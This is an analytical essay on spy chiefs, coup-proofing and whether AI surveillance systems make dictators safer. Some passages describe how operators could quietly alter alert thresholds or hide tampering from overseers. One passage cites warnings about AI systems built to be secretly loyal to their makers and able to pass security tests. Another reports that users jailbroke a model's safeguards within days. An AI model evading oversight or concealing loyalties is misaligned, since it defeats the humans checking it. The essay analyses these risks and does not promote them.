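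On 26 October 1979 Kim Jae-gyu, director of the Korean Central Intelligence Agency (KCIA), shot dead South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, and Park's chief bodyguard, Cha Ji-chul, while the three were dining together in a KCIA compound. The Star's *Assassin of South Korea's former President Park Chung-hee and chief bodyguard* (2025) reports that Kim was executed the following May after a military trial, and that a court in Seoul granted him a retrial 45 years later. The hearings began in July 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Jaegyu Retrial Begins 45 Years After Execution*.

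Kim's motive is still disputed. The military court found that he had aimed at insurrection, while his family says he wanted to end a dictatorship and sought nothing for himself, according to Bangkok Post's *Seoul retries ex-spy chief over 1979 assassination* (2025). He had also quarrelled with Cha over how to handle protests in Busan and Masan. His position gave him access to the president and a room full of his own men, but no army, and soldiers arrested him within hours.

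General Chun Doo-hwan, who ran a rival service, gained most from the killing. He headed the Defense Security Command, the military's counterintelligence agency, and took charge of investigating the murder. In December he used the investigation to arrest the army's chief of staff, and by the following September he was president. Park had divided his security services, which may have helped to stop Kim from taking over but did not protect Park or the government that followed him.

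Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, Tunisia's security chief, took power from President Habib Bourguiba in 1987 without firing a shot. He had run military security and the national police before he became interior minister in 1986 and prime minister in October 1987. The constitution made the prime minister the successor if the president could no longer serve. On the night of 6 November, Ben Ali summoned doctors, who signed a statement that Bourguiba, then 84, was medically unfit to govern. By morning Ben Ali was president, and he stayed in power for 23 years.

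Bourguiba was old and ailing, so the takeover looked lawful and other officials had an excuse to accept it. Ben Ali's security career also helped him, because few people could have resisted him once the police and the interior ministry were taking his orders. An AI system searching for unusual troop movements or secret meetings might have found little to report, and its reports would probably have gone to Ben Ali.

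In 2012, Omar al-Bashir's government in Sudan jailed Salah Gosh, a former intelligence chief, over an alleged coup plot. It pardoned him the next year, and in 2018 Bashir put him back in charge of the National Intelligence and Security Service. CMI, a Norwegian research institute, calls the reappointment the most significant move in Bashir's effort to win back old allies.

Mass protests began that December. Dawn's *Abandoned by the UAE, Sudan's Bashir was destined to fall*, a reprint of a Reuters investigation, describes the night of 10 April 2019. Gosh visited the palace and told Bashir that the protest camp outside the defence ministry would be contained or crushed. Bashir went to bed reassured and woke four hours later to find that regular soldiers had replaced his palace guards.

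Gosh had spent weeks preparing for the coup, according to sources who spoke to Reuters. He asked political prisoners and opposition groups for their support, and in the days before the coup he phoned intelligence officials in the United Arab Emirates to warn them. The sources had their own interests, and people who join a winning coup tend to exaggerate their part in it. But four of them described the palace visit, including one who was there.

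Gosh's contacts with the opposition fit Paine's account of guards who look for a future after the ruler is gone. Gosh failed to secure one. Protesters hated his agency, and he resigned two days after the coup. When he reassured Bashir, he was concealing a plot he had joined, which was a more direct betrayal than giving a false estimate of an enemy's strength. Better data on the generals would have protected Bashir only if it had reached him without going through Gosh.

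### Kazakhstan in January 2022

Kazakhstan is the case closest to a modern surveillance state and the hardest to interpret. Its first president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, handed the presidency to Kassym-Jomart Tokayev in 2019 but kept his lifetime chairmanship of the Security Council. Karim Massimov, a former prime minister whom Nazarbayev had appointed in 2016, stayed on as head of the National Security Committee (KNB), the successor to the Soviet KGB. RFE/RL's *Journey To 'Judas'* reports that less sympathetic observers saw Massimov as a check on Tokayev. If they were right, Tokayev's main security agency served Nazarbayev.

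In July 2021 journalists obtained a list of phone numbers that clients of the Israeli company NSO Group had apparently selected as targets for its Pegasus spyware. Nearly 2,000 were linked to Kazakhstan, and reporters identified the owners of 92, according to *Trust No One* (2021) by OCCRP, a network of investigative reporters. Those 92 included Tokayev, his prime minister, other ministers, rich businessmen and members of the special services, but relatively few journalists or activists. OCCRP thought Kazakhstan's own security services had most likely chosen the numbers, but it had no forensic proof that the phones had been breached.

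Suspicion fell on Massimov. Dimash Alzhanov, an activist and analyst whose own phone was hacked, told RFE/RL that he had no doubt Massimov ran the operation for Nazarbayev, since the KNB's task was "to control the regime from within and society from above". Eurasianet suggested that someone may instead have been vetting the men, because the alleged surveillance of Tokayev dated from before he became president and two others on the list were also about to take more important jobs. According to The Times of Central Asia, nobody has established who ordered the surveillance.

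Tokayev dismissed the head of his bodyguards, Kalmukhanbet Kasymov, about a week after the spyware revelations, without giving a reason. Yermek Sagimbayev became head of the service that protects the president in August. Some commentators linked the change to the revelations but had no direct evidence.

The following January, protests over fuel prices spread across the country and turned violent, and 238 people died. On 5 January Tokayev dismissed Massimov and took over Nazarbayev's chairmanship of the Security Council. The next day he put Sagimbayev in charge of the KNB. Massimov was already in detention by then, according to the official account. Troops from a Russian-led alliance came to support the government. The Diplomat's *Karim Massimov, Former Kazakh Intelligence Chief, Sentenced to 18 Years on Treason* (2023) reported that a court sentenced him in April 2023 to 18 years in prison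 for treason, an attempted coup and abuse of power. Three of his former deputies also went to prison.

The court held the trial in secret, so outsiders can't check the evidence. The prosecutor general alleged that plotters had prepared the coup throughout 2021. When asked whether Massimov was the main organiser, he answered "You can say so," according to Vlast, a Kazakh news site. But Reuters reported that the authorities never said who was supposed to become president. bne IntelliNews' *There’s something very ‘JFK’ about the secrets of Kazakhstan’s Bloody January* quotes sources who alleged that the plotters wanted to install Nazarbayev's nephew Samat Abish, a senior KNB official. Abish received only a suspended sentence, for abuse of office.

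Massimov's supporters call him a scapegoat, and a United Nations working group found his arrest and pretrial detention arbitrary. Alzhanov was convinced that Massimov spied on Tokayev but thought it unrealistic that he had masterminded a coup. Someone may have tried to use the protests against Tokayev, but the public evidence doesn't show that Massimov led any such attempt.

Massimov, the security chief, had access to the state's best surveillance, but it did not protect him from President Tokayev. If the charges against him are true, he tried to remove Tokayev and failed. Even if they are false, Tokayev got rid of him within a day or so in the middle of a crisis. Tokayev had legal authority, a bodyguard service led by a man he had recently promoted, and foreign troops on the way.

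Tokayev removed Massimov's successor, Sagimbayev, even more easily. In November 2026 the KNB arrested the heads of the sovereign wealth fund and the state railway on suspicion of corruption. Five days later Tokayev dismissed Sagimbayev by decree, as Eurasianet's *Intrigue In Kazakhstan’s Top Echelons Of Power Playing Out Behind Closed Doors* reports. The president's spokesman called the corruption case "beyond doubt" but said security and law enforcement agencies had committed lapses. The KNB had gained its powers to investigate corruption only in June 2025, according to Interfax's *Президент Казахстана сменил главу Комитета нацбезопасности*. There is no public sign that Sagimbayev was disloyal or resisted his dismissal.

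### How common is betrayal?

There seems to be no published count comparing coups led by intelligence or police chiefs with those led by army officers. The usual definitions of a coup cover both, and a dataset that separates military coups from palace coups could put a coup led by a spy chief in either category. By a rough count of the eleven successful coups between 2020 and 2025 named earlier, commanders of presidential guards led two, in Niger and Gabon, and army officers led the rest. No serving intelligence or police chief led any of them.

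This suggests that security chiefs seldom lead coups, which is unsurprising since most command few troops. But counting only coup leaders misses men like Gosh, who helped the generals by keeping the ruler calm, and assassins like Kim, who kill the ruler but don't take power.

Another approach is to count all the chiefs of one agency, including the loyal ones. Park had eight KCIA directors in eighteen years, and one killed him. Another, Kim Hyung-wook, fled to the United States and testified against him before Congress. The KGB had seven chairmen between its creation in 1954 and the coup attempt against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991. Vladimir Semichastny helped remove Khrushchev in 1964, and Vladimir Kryuchkov helped lead the 1991 attempt.

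In total, three of the fifteen chiefs moved against the ruler while they held the post, or about one every eighteen years. The rate for security chiefs in general is probably lower, because these two agencies are well known partly because their chiefs betrayed rulers.

Rulers have often removed security chiefs with little trouble, especially when they first reduced the chief's power. Stalin moved Genrikh Yagoda from the secret police to the communications ministry in 1936 and had him arrested the next year. He later made Lavrenty Beria deputy to Yagoda's successor, Nikolai Yezhov, and Beria replaced Yezhov a few months later. Both Yagoda and Yezhov were shot. In Algeria, President Abdelaziz Bouteflika spent about two years transferring units away from the intelligence service before he retired Mohamed Mediène, its chief of 25 years, in 2015.

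In Chile, Augusto Pinochet dissolved his secret police, the DINA, in 1977 and replaced it with a new agency. The DINA's head, Manuel Contreras, had been among the most feared men in the country, but he left without resisting. Other chiefs have stayed loyal until the regime collapsed, including Ali Mamlouk, one of Syria's most powerful security officials, who served Bashar al-Asad until rebels took Damascus in December 2024. His loyalty fits Paine's argument that guards keep fighting when the challengers threaten them too.

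Former security officials can also come to power legally. Abiy Ahmed helped found Ethiopia's Information Network Security Agency, which handles cybersecurity and electronic surveillance, and was its acting head for a time before moving into civilian politics. In 2018, after Prime Minister Hailemariam Desalegn resigned, the ruling coalition elected Abiy chairman and parliament made him prime minister. His years at the agency may have given him useful contacts and knowledge, but there is no good evidence that he used its files to win. Within months he replaced the head of the main intelligence service, Getachew Assefa, who withdrew to his home region of Tigray and evaded arrest.

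### Dividing the services

Because any one guard may prove disloyal, rulers usually employ several. In *Coup-Proofing* (1999), James Quinlivan studied how Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria kept their armies out of power. Their rulers relied on relatives and trusted communities, and built armed forces parallel to the regular army. A parallel force can be much smaller than the army, because it only has to hold off the rebel units that can reach the capital. The rulers also set up several security agencies with overlapping duties, which watched the army and one another and had their own lines of communication to the leadership.

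Modern Russia follows the same principle, keeping the service that guards Putin separate from the FSB, the main domestic security agency, and from the National Guard. Kotkin writes that authoritarian rulers give agencies overlapping jurisdictions to keep them hostile to one another, and that presidential bodyguards almost never belong to the main security apparatus.

A second security service helps a ruler most when it decides for itself what to report. If two chiefs would each hide a plot from him one time in five, and they decide independently, both will hide it only one time in 25. But chiefs, like informants, may keep quiet about a plot they expect to succeed, or invent one to ruin a rival. With two services the ruler gets more reports, but he may find it harder to tell which are true.

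Creating a rival armed force to prevent a coup can also provoke one. *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (De Bruin 2020) compared how 110 countries organised their security forces between 1960 and 2010. Coup attempts were more likely to fail where the ruler had forces outside the army's command. But those forces didn't make attempts rarer, and an attempt became more likely in the year after a ruler created a new force. Soldiers may see a new force as a threat to their budget and status, and a coup is easiest before that force is ready.

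In Ghana, President Kwame Nkrumah built up a separate guard regiment that army officers resented. In 1966 they overthrew him with John Harlley, the head of the police, who had earlier run the police intelligence branch. In Sudan, President Omar al-Bashir built up the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group under Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, partly as protection against his own army. Dagalo joined the generals who deposed Bashir in 2019, and four years later his men and the army went to war with each other.

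Dividing the security services has another drawback, which bears on whether a ruler should aim surveillance at his palace or at the public. In *Dictators and Their Secret Police*, Sheena Chestnut Greitens (2016) argues that the best organisation for preventing coups is close to the worst for controlling a population. A ruler who mainly fears insiders splits his services and recruits from groups he trusts. The agencies then compete and withhold information from one another, and they have few contacts among the groups they exclude. Since they can't tell who their opponents are, they use more violence against more people.

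A ruler who mainly fears the public does better with a unified service that recruits widely. Greitens studied Taiwan, the Philippines and South Korea. In Taiwan, Chiang Kai-shek brought competing agencies under central control from about 1950, and state violence later fell as the agencies got better at identifying suspects. In the Philippines, Ferdinand Marcos's services became more fragmented, and violence rose. Other things also changed in both countries, including the strength of the regimes' opponents, but Greitens's explanation is plausible because police who don't share files will arrest the wrong people more often.

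China may have found a partial way around this trade-off. In *The Sentinel State* (2024), Minxin Pei describes how the Communist Party divides surveillance among several organisations. The Ministry of State Security deals mainly with espionage and foreign links, special police units watch political suspects, and ordinary police stations do much of the routine monitoring. Universities, state companies and neighbourhood committees supply informants. Party committees at each level coordinate the work, so the agencies can cooperate without any becoming as powerful as the KGB or the Stasi.

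Few dictators could copy this, because it needs a disciplined party with members in almost every workplace and neighbourhood. It also leaves the coordinators in a strong position. When the security chief Zhou Yongkang, later caught in Xi's anti-corruption campaign, retired in 2012, the party did not give his successor his seat on the Politburo Standing Committee. Pei's account also suggests why a ruler might hesitate to let AI merge the agencies' records, since not knowing what the others know helps keep each agency from becoming a threat.

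## Do the people who run a regime's AI become a new threat to the ruler?

A ruler who merges his agencies' records needs people to run the merged system. They repair it, retrain its models when the data change, and decide which alerts reach him. The political scientist Seva Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier argue in "The AI Autocrat" (Foreign Affairs, October 2026) that dictators will come to depend on these people, who will gain power as a result.

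Gunitsky (2026) argues in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* that dictators who hope AI will free them from unreliable subordinates still need a small staff of engineers and data scientists to maintain it. The ruler can't evaluate this technical work. The engineers choose what information to pass on and how to present it, and they can change which threats the system flags without anyone in the palace noticing. Gunitsky and Schneier call them "digital praetorians", after the Praetorian Guard, the soldiers who protected Rome's emperors and auctioned the throne in AD 193.

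In Gunitsky and Schneier's scenario, the engineers have made a deal with a challenger who moves against the ruler, as the Wagner mercenary group did in Russia in 2023. Without attacking anyone, they delay alerts by a few hours, degrade a camera feed or disable a recognition system, so the ruler can't see what is happening until it is too late.

### From running the software to holding power

The argument depends on four claims: the ruler can't judge the engineers' work, they can distort it unnoticed, he can't easily replace them, and all this gives them political power.

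Vladimir Putin seems to fit the claim about judgment. He doesn't use the internet, according to Global Voices' *AI warfare triggers Putin, as Kremlin moves to dismantle the last pieces* (2026). In an analysis summarised in Verkkouutiset's *Venäjän eliitti hermoilee*, Tatiana Stanovaya of the Carnegie Endowment says that the FSB proposed Russia's recent internet controls and that Putin approved them while understanding little of what was going on.

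Rulers have always relied on experts whose work they couldn't do themselves. Stalin couldn't design a bomber, but he could find out whether it flew. A system that looks for plots gives a ruler much less feedback. A year without alerts looks the same whether nobody was plotting, the system was broken or its operators were hiding something. The ruler could test the system by having a trusted officer behave like a plotter and seeing whether an alert arrives. This would expose faulty software or lazy staff, but not an engineer who reports everyone except one friend.

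An engineer could protect that friend by raising the system's threshold for flagging him or by deleting his phone number from the list it tracks. He could also lower the threshold for an enemy. Salah Gosh had to lie to Omar al-Bashir in person when he deceived him in Sudan, but an engineer could blame a server fault.

The best evidence that such tampering can go unnoticed comes from a democracy and did not involve AI. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders tapped the phones of about a hundred people in Greece, including Prime Minister Kostas Karamanlis and several ministers. According to *The Athens Affair* (2007), by Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis, the intruders switched on police wiretap software that was already in the phone company Vodafone's exchanges, then altered the exchanges' programs to hide this. Vodafone had not bought the extra program that would have kept a record of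 wiretaps. The tapping went on for months, until a problem with undelivered text messages led technicians to the hidden code.

A dictator would have some protection against engineers who hide evidence of a plot, because he also hears from informants, bodyguards, relatives and foreign governments. Engineers can hide a suspicious pattern of phone calls much more easily than a column of tanks, so their help is most useful to plotters in the secret stage of a coup, before any troops move.

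Gunitsky cites Russia as evidence that regimes find engineers hard to replace. IT specialists began to leave Russia after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and the Kremlin responded by letting tech workers defer conscription, exempting their firms from taxes and subsidising their mortgages. When Putin ordered a mobilisation that September, IT workers received waivers. Gunitsky argues that a surveillance system needs only a few engineers, but a regime can't know in advance which ones and can't train substitutes quickly, so it tries to keep them all.

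These concessions are good evidence that programmers were scarce, but weaker evidence that the Kremlin feared the ones who run its surveillance, because Russian banks, factories and weapons makers need programmers too. The state has also used fear. *The Cost of Russian Paranoia*, by Soldatov and Borogan, lists the digital development ministry among the many institutions whose officials the security services have arrested. Their more recent *Russia's Ministry of Control* (2026) describes major changes at the ministry to bring the internet industry under control.

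People with scarce skills don't always gain a say in who rules, either. Stalin kept some of his best engineers in prison laboratories. At one of them, in Marfino on the edge of Moscow, the prisoner Lev Kopelev compared voice recordings to help the secret police identify a man who had phoned the American embassy. Few people in the Soviet Union could have done this work, yet Kopelev remained a prisoner for years afterwards. A modern dictator would find it harder to rely on imprisoned engineers, because they can leave the country before he arrests them, and a resentful one can do bad work that nobody above him recognises.

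### Rivals or allies?

Engineers command no troops, unlike the Praetorian Guard, which had thousands. When the guard deserted Nero in AD 68, he lost the armed men who protected him. A ruler whose engineers desert him loses information, but he can still use his guards if he finds out in time.

Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that autocrats with excellent surveillance still rely on people to carry out coercion, and those people can shirk, disobey or defect. An engineer who wants to take power has the same problem. He may know where every general is, but he needs someone willing to arrest the president. In Naunihal Singh's account of coups, plotters win by convincing other commanders that they have already won, and high rank helps them do it. This would be hard for the engineer who maintains the phone database, since most commanders have probably never heard of him.

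An engineer who helps run the regime's AI could still be an extremely valuable recruit. In the earlier example of a heavily monitored plot, each approach to a potential recruit had a 15 percent chance of exposing the plotters, and their best plan, with four approaches, succeeded 26 percent of the time. Suppose they first approach an engineer, at the same 15 percent risk, and he agrees to hide their communications. Only ordinary informers can now expose them, at a risk of 5 percent per approach, so they can approach ten more people. Their chance of success rises to about 41 percent (0.85 × 0.95<sup>10</sup> × 0.8). With these numbers, approaching the engineer improves their chances unless the risk that he will expose them is above about 45 percent.

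The plotters have to offer the engineer something, but he has reason to doubt their promises. A new ruler would know that the engineer had betrayed the last one, would be no better at checking his work, and might replace the whole staff. A skilled engineer can often earn a good living abroad, so he may have less to gain from a coup than a general who wants to be president. He is more likely to take the risk if he expects a purge, owes his career to one of the plotters, or is paid in advance.

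He could also do harm without joining a plot, by leaking what he finds. In September 2000, a Peruvian television channel broadcast a video of the intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, bribing a congressman. Montesinos had made the recording himself, and someone with access to his collection passed it on. President Alberto Fujimori already had other troubles, including a disputed election, but within two days of the broadcast he announced early elections, and by November he had fled to Japan.

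The agency director or company owner who employs the engineers is more likely to become a rival than the engineers themselves. He has rank, money and access to the ruler, and he can order his staff to change an alert. AI might make a disloyal security chief more convincing, since he could show the ruler a chart instead of relying on his word. But he would need technicians to falsify the chart, and any of them could warn the ruler.

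Company owners without troops or allies in the security services can be easy to subdue, even if they control a lot of data. In 2020 Jack Ma was China's most famous technology businessman and controlled an enormous store of data on Chinese consumers. After he criticised financial regulators in a speech that October, the authorities stopped the share sale of his payments company, Ant Group, days before it was due, and he largely disappeared from public view.

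More advanced AI could make it possible to stage a coup without human troops. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) warns that the leaders of AI projects could build systems secretly loyal to them, such as military robots that pass security tests. This would require AI that is broadly more capable than humans, and armies that have given it control of their weapons. Someone who runs a database of phone records is in a much weaker position, and as long as soldiers are human, he threatens the ruler mainly as someone else's ally.

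### The algorithm and the defence minister

The historian Yuval Noah Harari describes a similar danger in *Nexus* (2024), but his concern is the algorithm itself. In his story, a surveillance algorithm wakes a dictator at night and warns him that his defence minister, whom he had thought loyal, plans to assassinate him in the morning. It asks for permission to kill the minister first. The dictator might be killed if he ignores the warning, but if he trusts the algorithm, he becomes its puppet, because it can remove anyone by accusing them.

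Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the defence minister is plotting this year, and the AI system flags 90 percent of plotters and 1 percent of loyal people. Suppose ignoring a real plot would do the ruler 10 units of harm, and removing a loyal minister would do him 2. He should then remove the minister if the chance that he is guilty is above about 17 percent (2 divided by 12). Whether an alert justifies removal depends on how likely it is that someone, or the algorithm, would forge one against a loyal minister.

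| Chance of a forged alert | Chance that a flagged minister is guilty | Ruler's better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48% | Remove him |
| 2% | 23% | Remove him |
| 5% | 13% | Ignore the alert |

In the middle row, the ruler should act even though the alert is probably false, so anyone who can forge an alert can choose which minister falls next. In the bottom row, forgery is so likely that the ruler should ignore alerts, which means the system can't protect him from a real plot. A forger who wants to keep his influence must therefore forge alerts only rarely.

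Harari compares his dictator to the Roman emperor Tiberius. Lucius Aelius Sejanus, who commanded the Praetorian Guard, encouraged Tiberius's fear of assassins. In AD 26 Tiberius left Rome, and he soon settled on the island of Capri. Sejanus controlled much of the information that reached him there, and used that control to destroy his rivals. Harari takes the story to show that power belongs to whoever controls the point where a ruler's channels of information meet.

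The rest of the story is more encouraging for dictators. In AD 31 Tiberius turned on Sejanus. According to the ancient historian Josephus, the emperor's sister-in-law Antonia had warned him through a trusted slave. Tiberius secretly gave command of the guard to another officer, Macro, and sent the Senate a letter denouncing Sejanus, who went to hear it expecting a promotion and was dead by nightfall. One message that bypassed Sejanus may have been enough to end his years of control, although Tiberius also needed Macro to carry out his orders. Tacitus later wrote that Macro had Tiberius smothered, but other ancient accounts differ.

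Harari's dictator has only hours to decide and one source of information. A real ruler would usually have other options. He could cancel his morning meeting, double his guard, or ask a different service to check where the minister's alleged hit squad is. That check helps only if the other service doesn't get its information from the same system.

### Pooled data and divided agencies

AI finds plots by combining records that different agencies hold, but dictators have usually kept those agencies apart for their own safety. A ruler who combines these records gives up part of this protection, because the people who run the combined system can see everything and the other agencies can no longer check them.

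Russia seems to be moving towards one dominant agency. Stanovaya calls the state-backed messaging app MAX completely transparent to the security services. Officials who used to organise political work on Telegram have come under pressure to switch to MAX. That work often involves business interests, so what they write there can expose them to the security services. She also describes a creeping FSB takeover of domestic politics. If she is right, Putin gets more information about his officials, but it comes through the FSB.

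Pooling data can also make it worse. Soldatov and Borogan report that state institutions and private companies have started to withhold accurate information because they fear the FSB. A program that combines thirty ministries' files will miss a good deal if half of the ministries have stopped keeping records.

A single store of data also attracts foreign spies. Russia reportedly took part of Putin's protective surveillance offline because of this danger after the killing of Ali Khamenei. According to a Financial Times account relayed in *Paranoia la Kremlin* (Vlădescu, 2026), Israeli intelligence had collected millions of hours of video from Iranian traffic cameras, which helped it work out when and where Khamenei would meet an adviser. In 2023, Russia had 508,000 cameras with AI, 216,000 of them in Moscow, where the country's leaders live and work.

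A ruler could keep everything in one central system, run several competing systems, or have a separate body audit the central one. For a rough comparison, suppose a central system finds 65 percent of plots and its operators hide one in five of those. Two rival systems each find only 35 percent, because each sees only some of the records, and their operators also hide one in five of the plots they find. Auditors of a central system uncover half of what its operators hide. Suppose also that all these chances are independent.

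| Design | Ruler learns of a plot | Ruler learns of it if the operators of one system have joined | Whom he must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| One central system | 52% | 0% | The operators and their chief |
| Two rival systems | 48% | 28% | At least one of the two staffs |
| One central system with audit | 59% | 33% | The auditors and whoever stores the logs |

The central system does slightly better than the rival systems in general, but it is useless against its own operators. How the rival systems compare with the audited system depends on how much detection they lose by not sharing records. If each found 45 percent of plots instead of 35, the ruler would learn of 59 percent overall, as many as with an audit. Rival systems also produce two sets of false alarms. Giving both agencies all the records would improve detection, but the staff of both would then have access to every secret.

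Auditors can check the operators' work without understanding the AI model, mainly by reading logs of who searched for what, who changed a threshold and who deleted a name. If an engineer took a general off the watch list, an auditor can ask him why. A copy of the logs has to go to computers the operators don't control, so that they can't alter every copy. This makes tampering riskier, but an engineer could still hide a bias in the way he trains the model, which a log of searches wouldn't reveal.

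Even a rich and experienced agency can find this difficult. Edward Snowden, a contractor at the US National Security Agency who had worked as a system administrator, copied a huge number of the agency's secret files and gave them to journalists in 2013. The agency then announced that two administrators would have to act together for certain tasks. Months later, officials admitted that they still didn't know everything he had taken.

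An audit creates another problem for a dictator, because a complete log records his own requests. It would show if he had asked for his brother's messages or had a nephew's name removed. He may prefer a system without such records, but then his engineers' work would go unrecorded too. If he keeps the logs, the auditors know his secrets as well as everyone else's, and he has to trust the chief they report to.

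### Buying AI from abroad

Gunitsky and Schneier assumed in their essay that the "digital praetorians" who run a regime's AI would come from the regime's own people. Gunitsky now thinks that many will be foreigners, because most autocracies can't build the most advanced AI and will have to rent it. Even in China, private companies such as DeepSeek and Baidu, rather than the party or the state, build the leading models.

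Rulers have long used foreign guards against coups because foreigners lack family ties to rival factions. The Byzantine emperors employed the Varangian Guard, whose members were at first mostly Scandinavians. Bahrain's monarchy has staffed its police mostly with Pakistanis. Gunitsky writes that in 2011 Abu Dhabi's crown prince, Mohamed bin Zayed, paid half a billion dollars to the company of Erik Prince, an American military contractor, for a foreign battalion that could put down revolts at home. Mohamed is now president of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), where a retired Australian general, Mike Hindmarsh, commanded the Presidential Guard for years.

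A giant AI data centre in Abu Dhabi will put foreigners in a somewhat similar position. Two American companies, Oracle and ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, will operate it. Their managers couldn't take over the country, and they have no obvious interest in which member of the ruling family governs it. But the companies must obey the US government, which could order them to cut off service or threaten a cutoff to win a concession.

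Such a cut-off happened in June 2026, though not because of the UAE. The American company Anthropic released an AI model called Fable on 9 June. Three days later the US government used its export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from using it. According to Schneier (2026), in *Essays*, the company couldn't tell foreigners from Americans, so it shut off access for everyone. Gunitsky reports that the order covered Anthropic's two most advanced models and that the controls lasted until 30 June. A security service that relied on these models would have lost access for more than two weeks, and it couldn't have known how long the ban would last.

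An AI supplier can cut off a customer's access more reliably than it can control how the customer uses the model. Schneier noted in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that users got around Fable's safeguards against cyberattacks within days. A regime might likewise find a way around a company's ban on political surveillance, but no prompt will restore its access once the company has switched the model off.

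Spyware customers have faced a similar problem. Israel's government licenses exports of tools like Pegasus, and in 2021 the Israeli newspaper Calcalist reported that the government had cut the list of countries eligible for cyber exports from 102 to 37. Morocco, Saudi Arabia and the UAE were among the countries removed.

A ruler can reduce this risk by buying from several countries. Dergacheva (2026), in *How Authoritarian States Are Building an International Market for Digital Surveillance*, describes a growing trade that may offer alternatives to American suppliers. But a Chinese or Russian supplier may also face pressure from its own government. The ruler could instead download a model that anyone is allowed to run, such as DeepSeek's, and install it on his own computers, where nobody abroad could switch it off. However, he would need local engineers to run it, so he would again depend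 on the loyalty of the people he was trying not to rely on.

A dictator who relies on a foreign supplier risks having his AI system cut off. He would notice a cut-off immediately and could call up more guards, whereas he might never notice an alert that his own engineer had hidden. But the engineer can hide only what he has access to, while a foreign government can disable a whole system on the day of a crisis. A small, rich monarchy that already relies on the United States for its defence may find the added dependence acceptable, but a government that expects American sanctions probably would not.

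### Sheikh Tahnoon

The UAE has also put a member of the ruling family in charge of much of its AI. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, a brother of President Mohamed bin Zayed, became national security adviser in 2016. He chairs G42, the Abu Dhabi company building the data centre. He also chairs the emirate's council for AI and advanced technology and one of the world's largest sovereign wealth funds. There is no public sign that he is disloyal to the president, or that G42's systems monitor senior officials or the ruling family.

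His offices combine security, AI and money, which a ruler worried about coups might want to keep apart. The arrangement has clear advantages, though, for a government that trusts him. He can negotiate with American companies as both an investor and a senior official, and settle disputes between agencies that would otherwise refuse to share data. He also has far more to lose from a revolution than a hired manager.

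Michael Herb, in *All in the Family* (1999), argues that the Gulf monarchies have lasted partly because ruling families share out the most important state offices among their members. Abu Dhabi follows this pattern. The president's eldest son, Khaled, ran the State Security Department before becoming crown prince in 2023, and the president's other brothers hold senior posts, including the foreign ministry. Sheikh Tahnoon's relatives therefore have their own offices, staff and access to the president, so the president doesn't have to rely on one brother for all his information.

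Kinship protects the family's hold on power better than it protects an individual ruler. In 1995 Qatar's crown prince, Hamad bin Khalifa, deposed his father, who was abroad, and the same family continued to rule. A relative may be able to take the throne, which a hired engineer could never do, but he also has a reason to keep the monarchy strong. A president who has worked with his brother for decades can judge him much better than he can judge a stranger's code. But the president still can't check that code himself, and his brother must depend on engineers too.

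## Would replacing guards and officials with machines make a ruler safer?

The UAE's president has had decades to learn whether he can trust his brother. Most dictators know their subordinates less well, and many have protected themselves by appointing people who lack the skill to overthrow them. AI might offer another form of protection, because a ruler who replaces his guards and officials with machines no longer has to trust people to do those jobs.

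### Why dictators appoint mediocre people

Able subordinates serve a ruler better but are more dangerous to him, so he often has to choose between loyalty and competence. Egorov and Sonin explain this trade-off in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011). The political scientist Scott Gehlbach calls theirs the first model of it in autocracies.

In the model, a dictator relies on a vizier to protect him from enemies, some of them strong enough to win. A competent vizier is better at telling strong enemies from weak ones, which makes him a better protector but also helps him judge when an enemy is worth joining. An incompetent vizier stays loyal because, if he switched sides, he might well join an enemy who goes on to lose.

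Suppose, in a simplified version with made-up numbers, that three plots in ten are strong. A strong plot succeeds if the vizier joins it or fails to recognise the danger, and weak plots always fail. Keeping his post is worth 5 to the vizier, joining a plot that succeeds is worth 10, and any other outcome is worth nothing, so he joins a plot only if he thinks it is more likely than not to succeed.

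A mediocre vizier judges plots correctly 60 percent of the time. When he thinks a plot is strong, he is right only 39 percent of the time, so he stays loyal. An able vizier judges plots correctly 90 percent of the time. When he thinks a plot is strong, he is right 79 percent of the time, so he joins it.

| Who protects the ruler | Judges plots correctly | Response to a plot that looks strong | Plots that bring the ruler down |
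|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre vizier | 60% | Fights it | 12% |
| Able vizier | 90% | Joins it | 30% |
| Able machine with no ambition | 90% | Fights it | 3% |

The able vizier judges plots better, but the ruler is more than twice as likely to fall with him in the post. The ruler is safe only with someone who judges plots correctly less than 70 percent of the time. If four plots in ten were strong, that limit would drop to 60 percent. This fits Egorov and Sonin's conclusion that weak and vulnerable dictators have the most reason to accept a less competent vizier. The ruler could also buy the able vizier's loyalty, but would have to raise the value of the post from 5 to about 8.

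In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), one of the two economists calls their work a "toy model", which gives a rough idea of how things work but is often impractical for precise forecasts. Other models explain the same trade-off differently. Zakharov's *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (2016) emphasises what subordinates could do if they left the dictator's service. A minister who expects good work under the next ruler has less reason to take risks for this one. Gehlbach, Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja are working on a model in which the dictator's right-hand man can attempt a coup to replace him.

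A capable machine with no career to protect and no wish to rule would remove the trade-off in all of these accounts. But it would also have no stake in the ruler's survival. A mediocre vizier has a reason to fight for the ruler he owes everything to, because a new one would probably dismiss him. Once a usurper controlled the machine, it would obey him as readily as it had obeyed the ruler. The last row of the table holds only if nobody but the ruler can give the machine orders.

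### Which jobs matter in a coup?

Replacing people with machines prevents a coup only if those people could have taken part in one, so replacing tax clerks would do little to protect a ruler. The people who matter most command troops near the capital, guard the ruler, run the army's communications or pass on the ruler's orders. Anyone who can reach all the commanders at once is especially dangerous, because he can persuade them that a coup has already succeeded.

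Most of the automation that governments have announced is for jobs very different from those of guards and officials. Margarita Simonyan, who heads the Russian state network RT, has said that some of its presenters are AI-generated. Such presenters may spare the Kremlin some embarrassment, because they won't protest on air as Marina Ovsyannikova did in March 2022, when she walked onto the set of another state channel's evening news with an anti-war sign. But they could also help plotters in a coup. The Turkish plotters of 2016 had to force a presenter to read their statement, whereas plotters who captured a studio with generated presenters could have them read anything.

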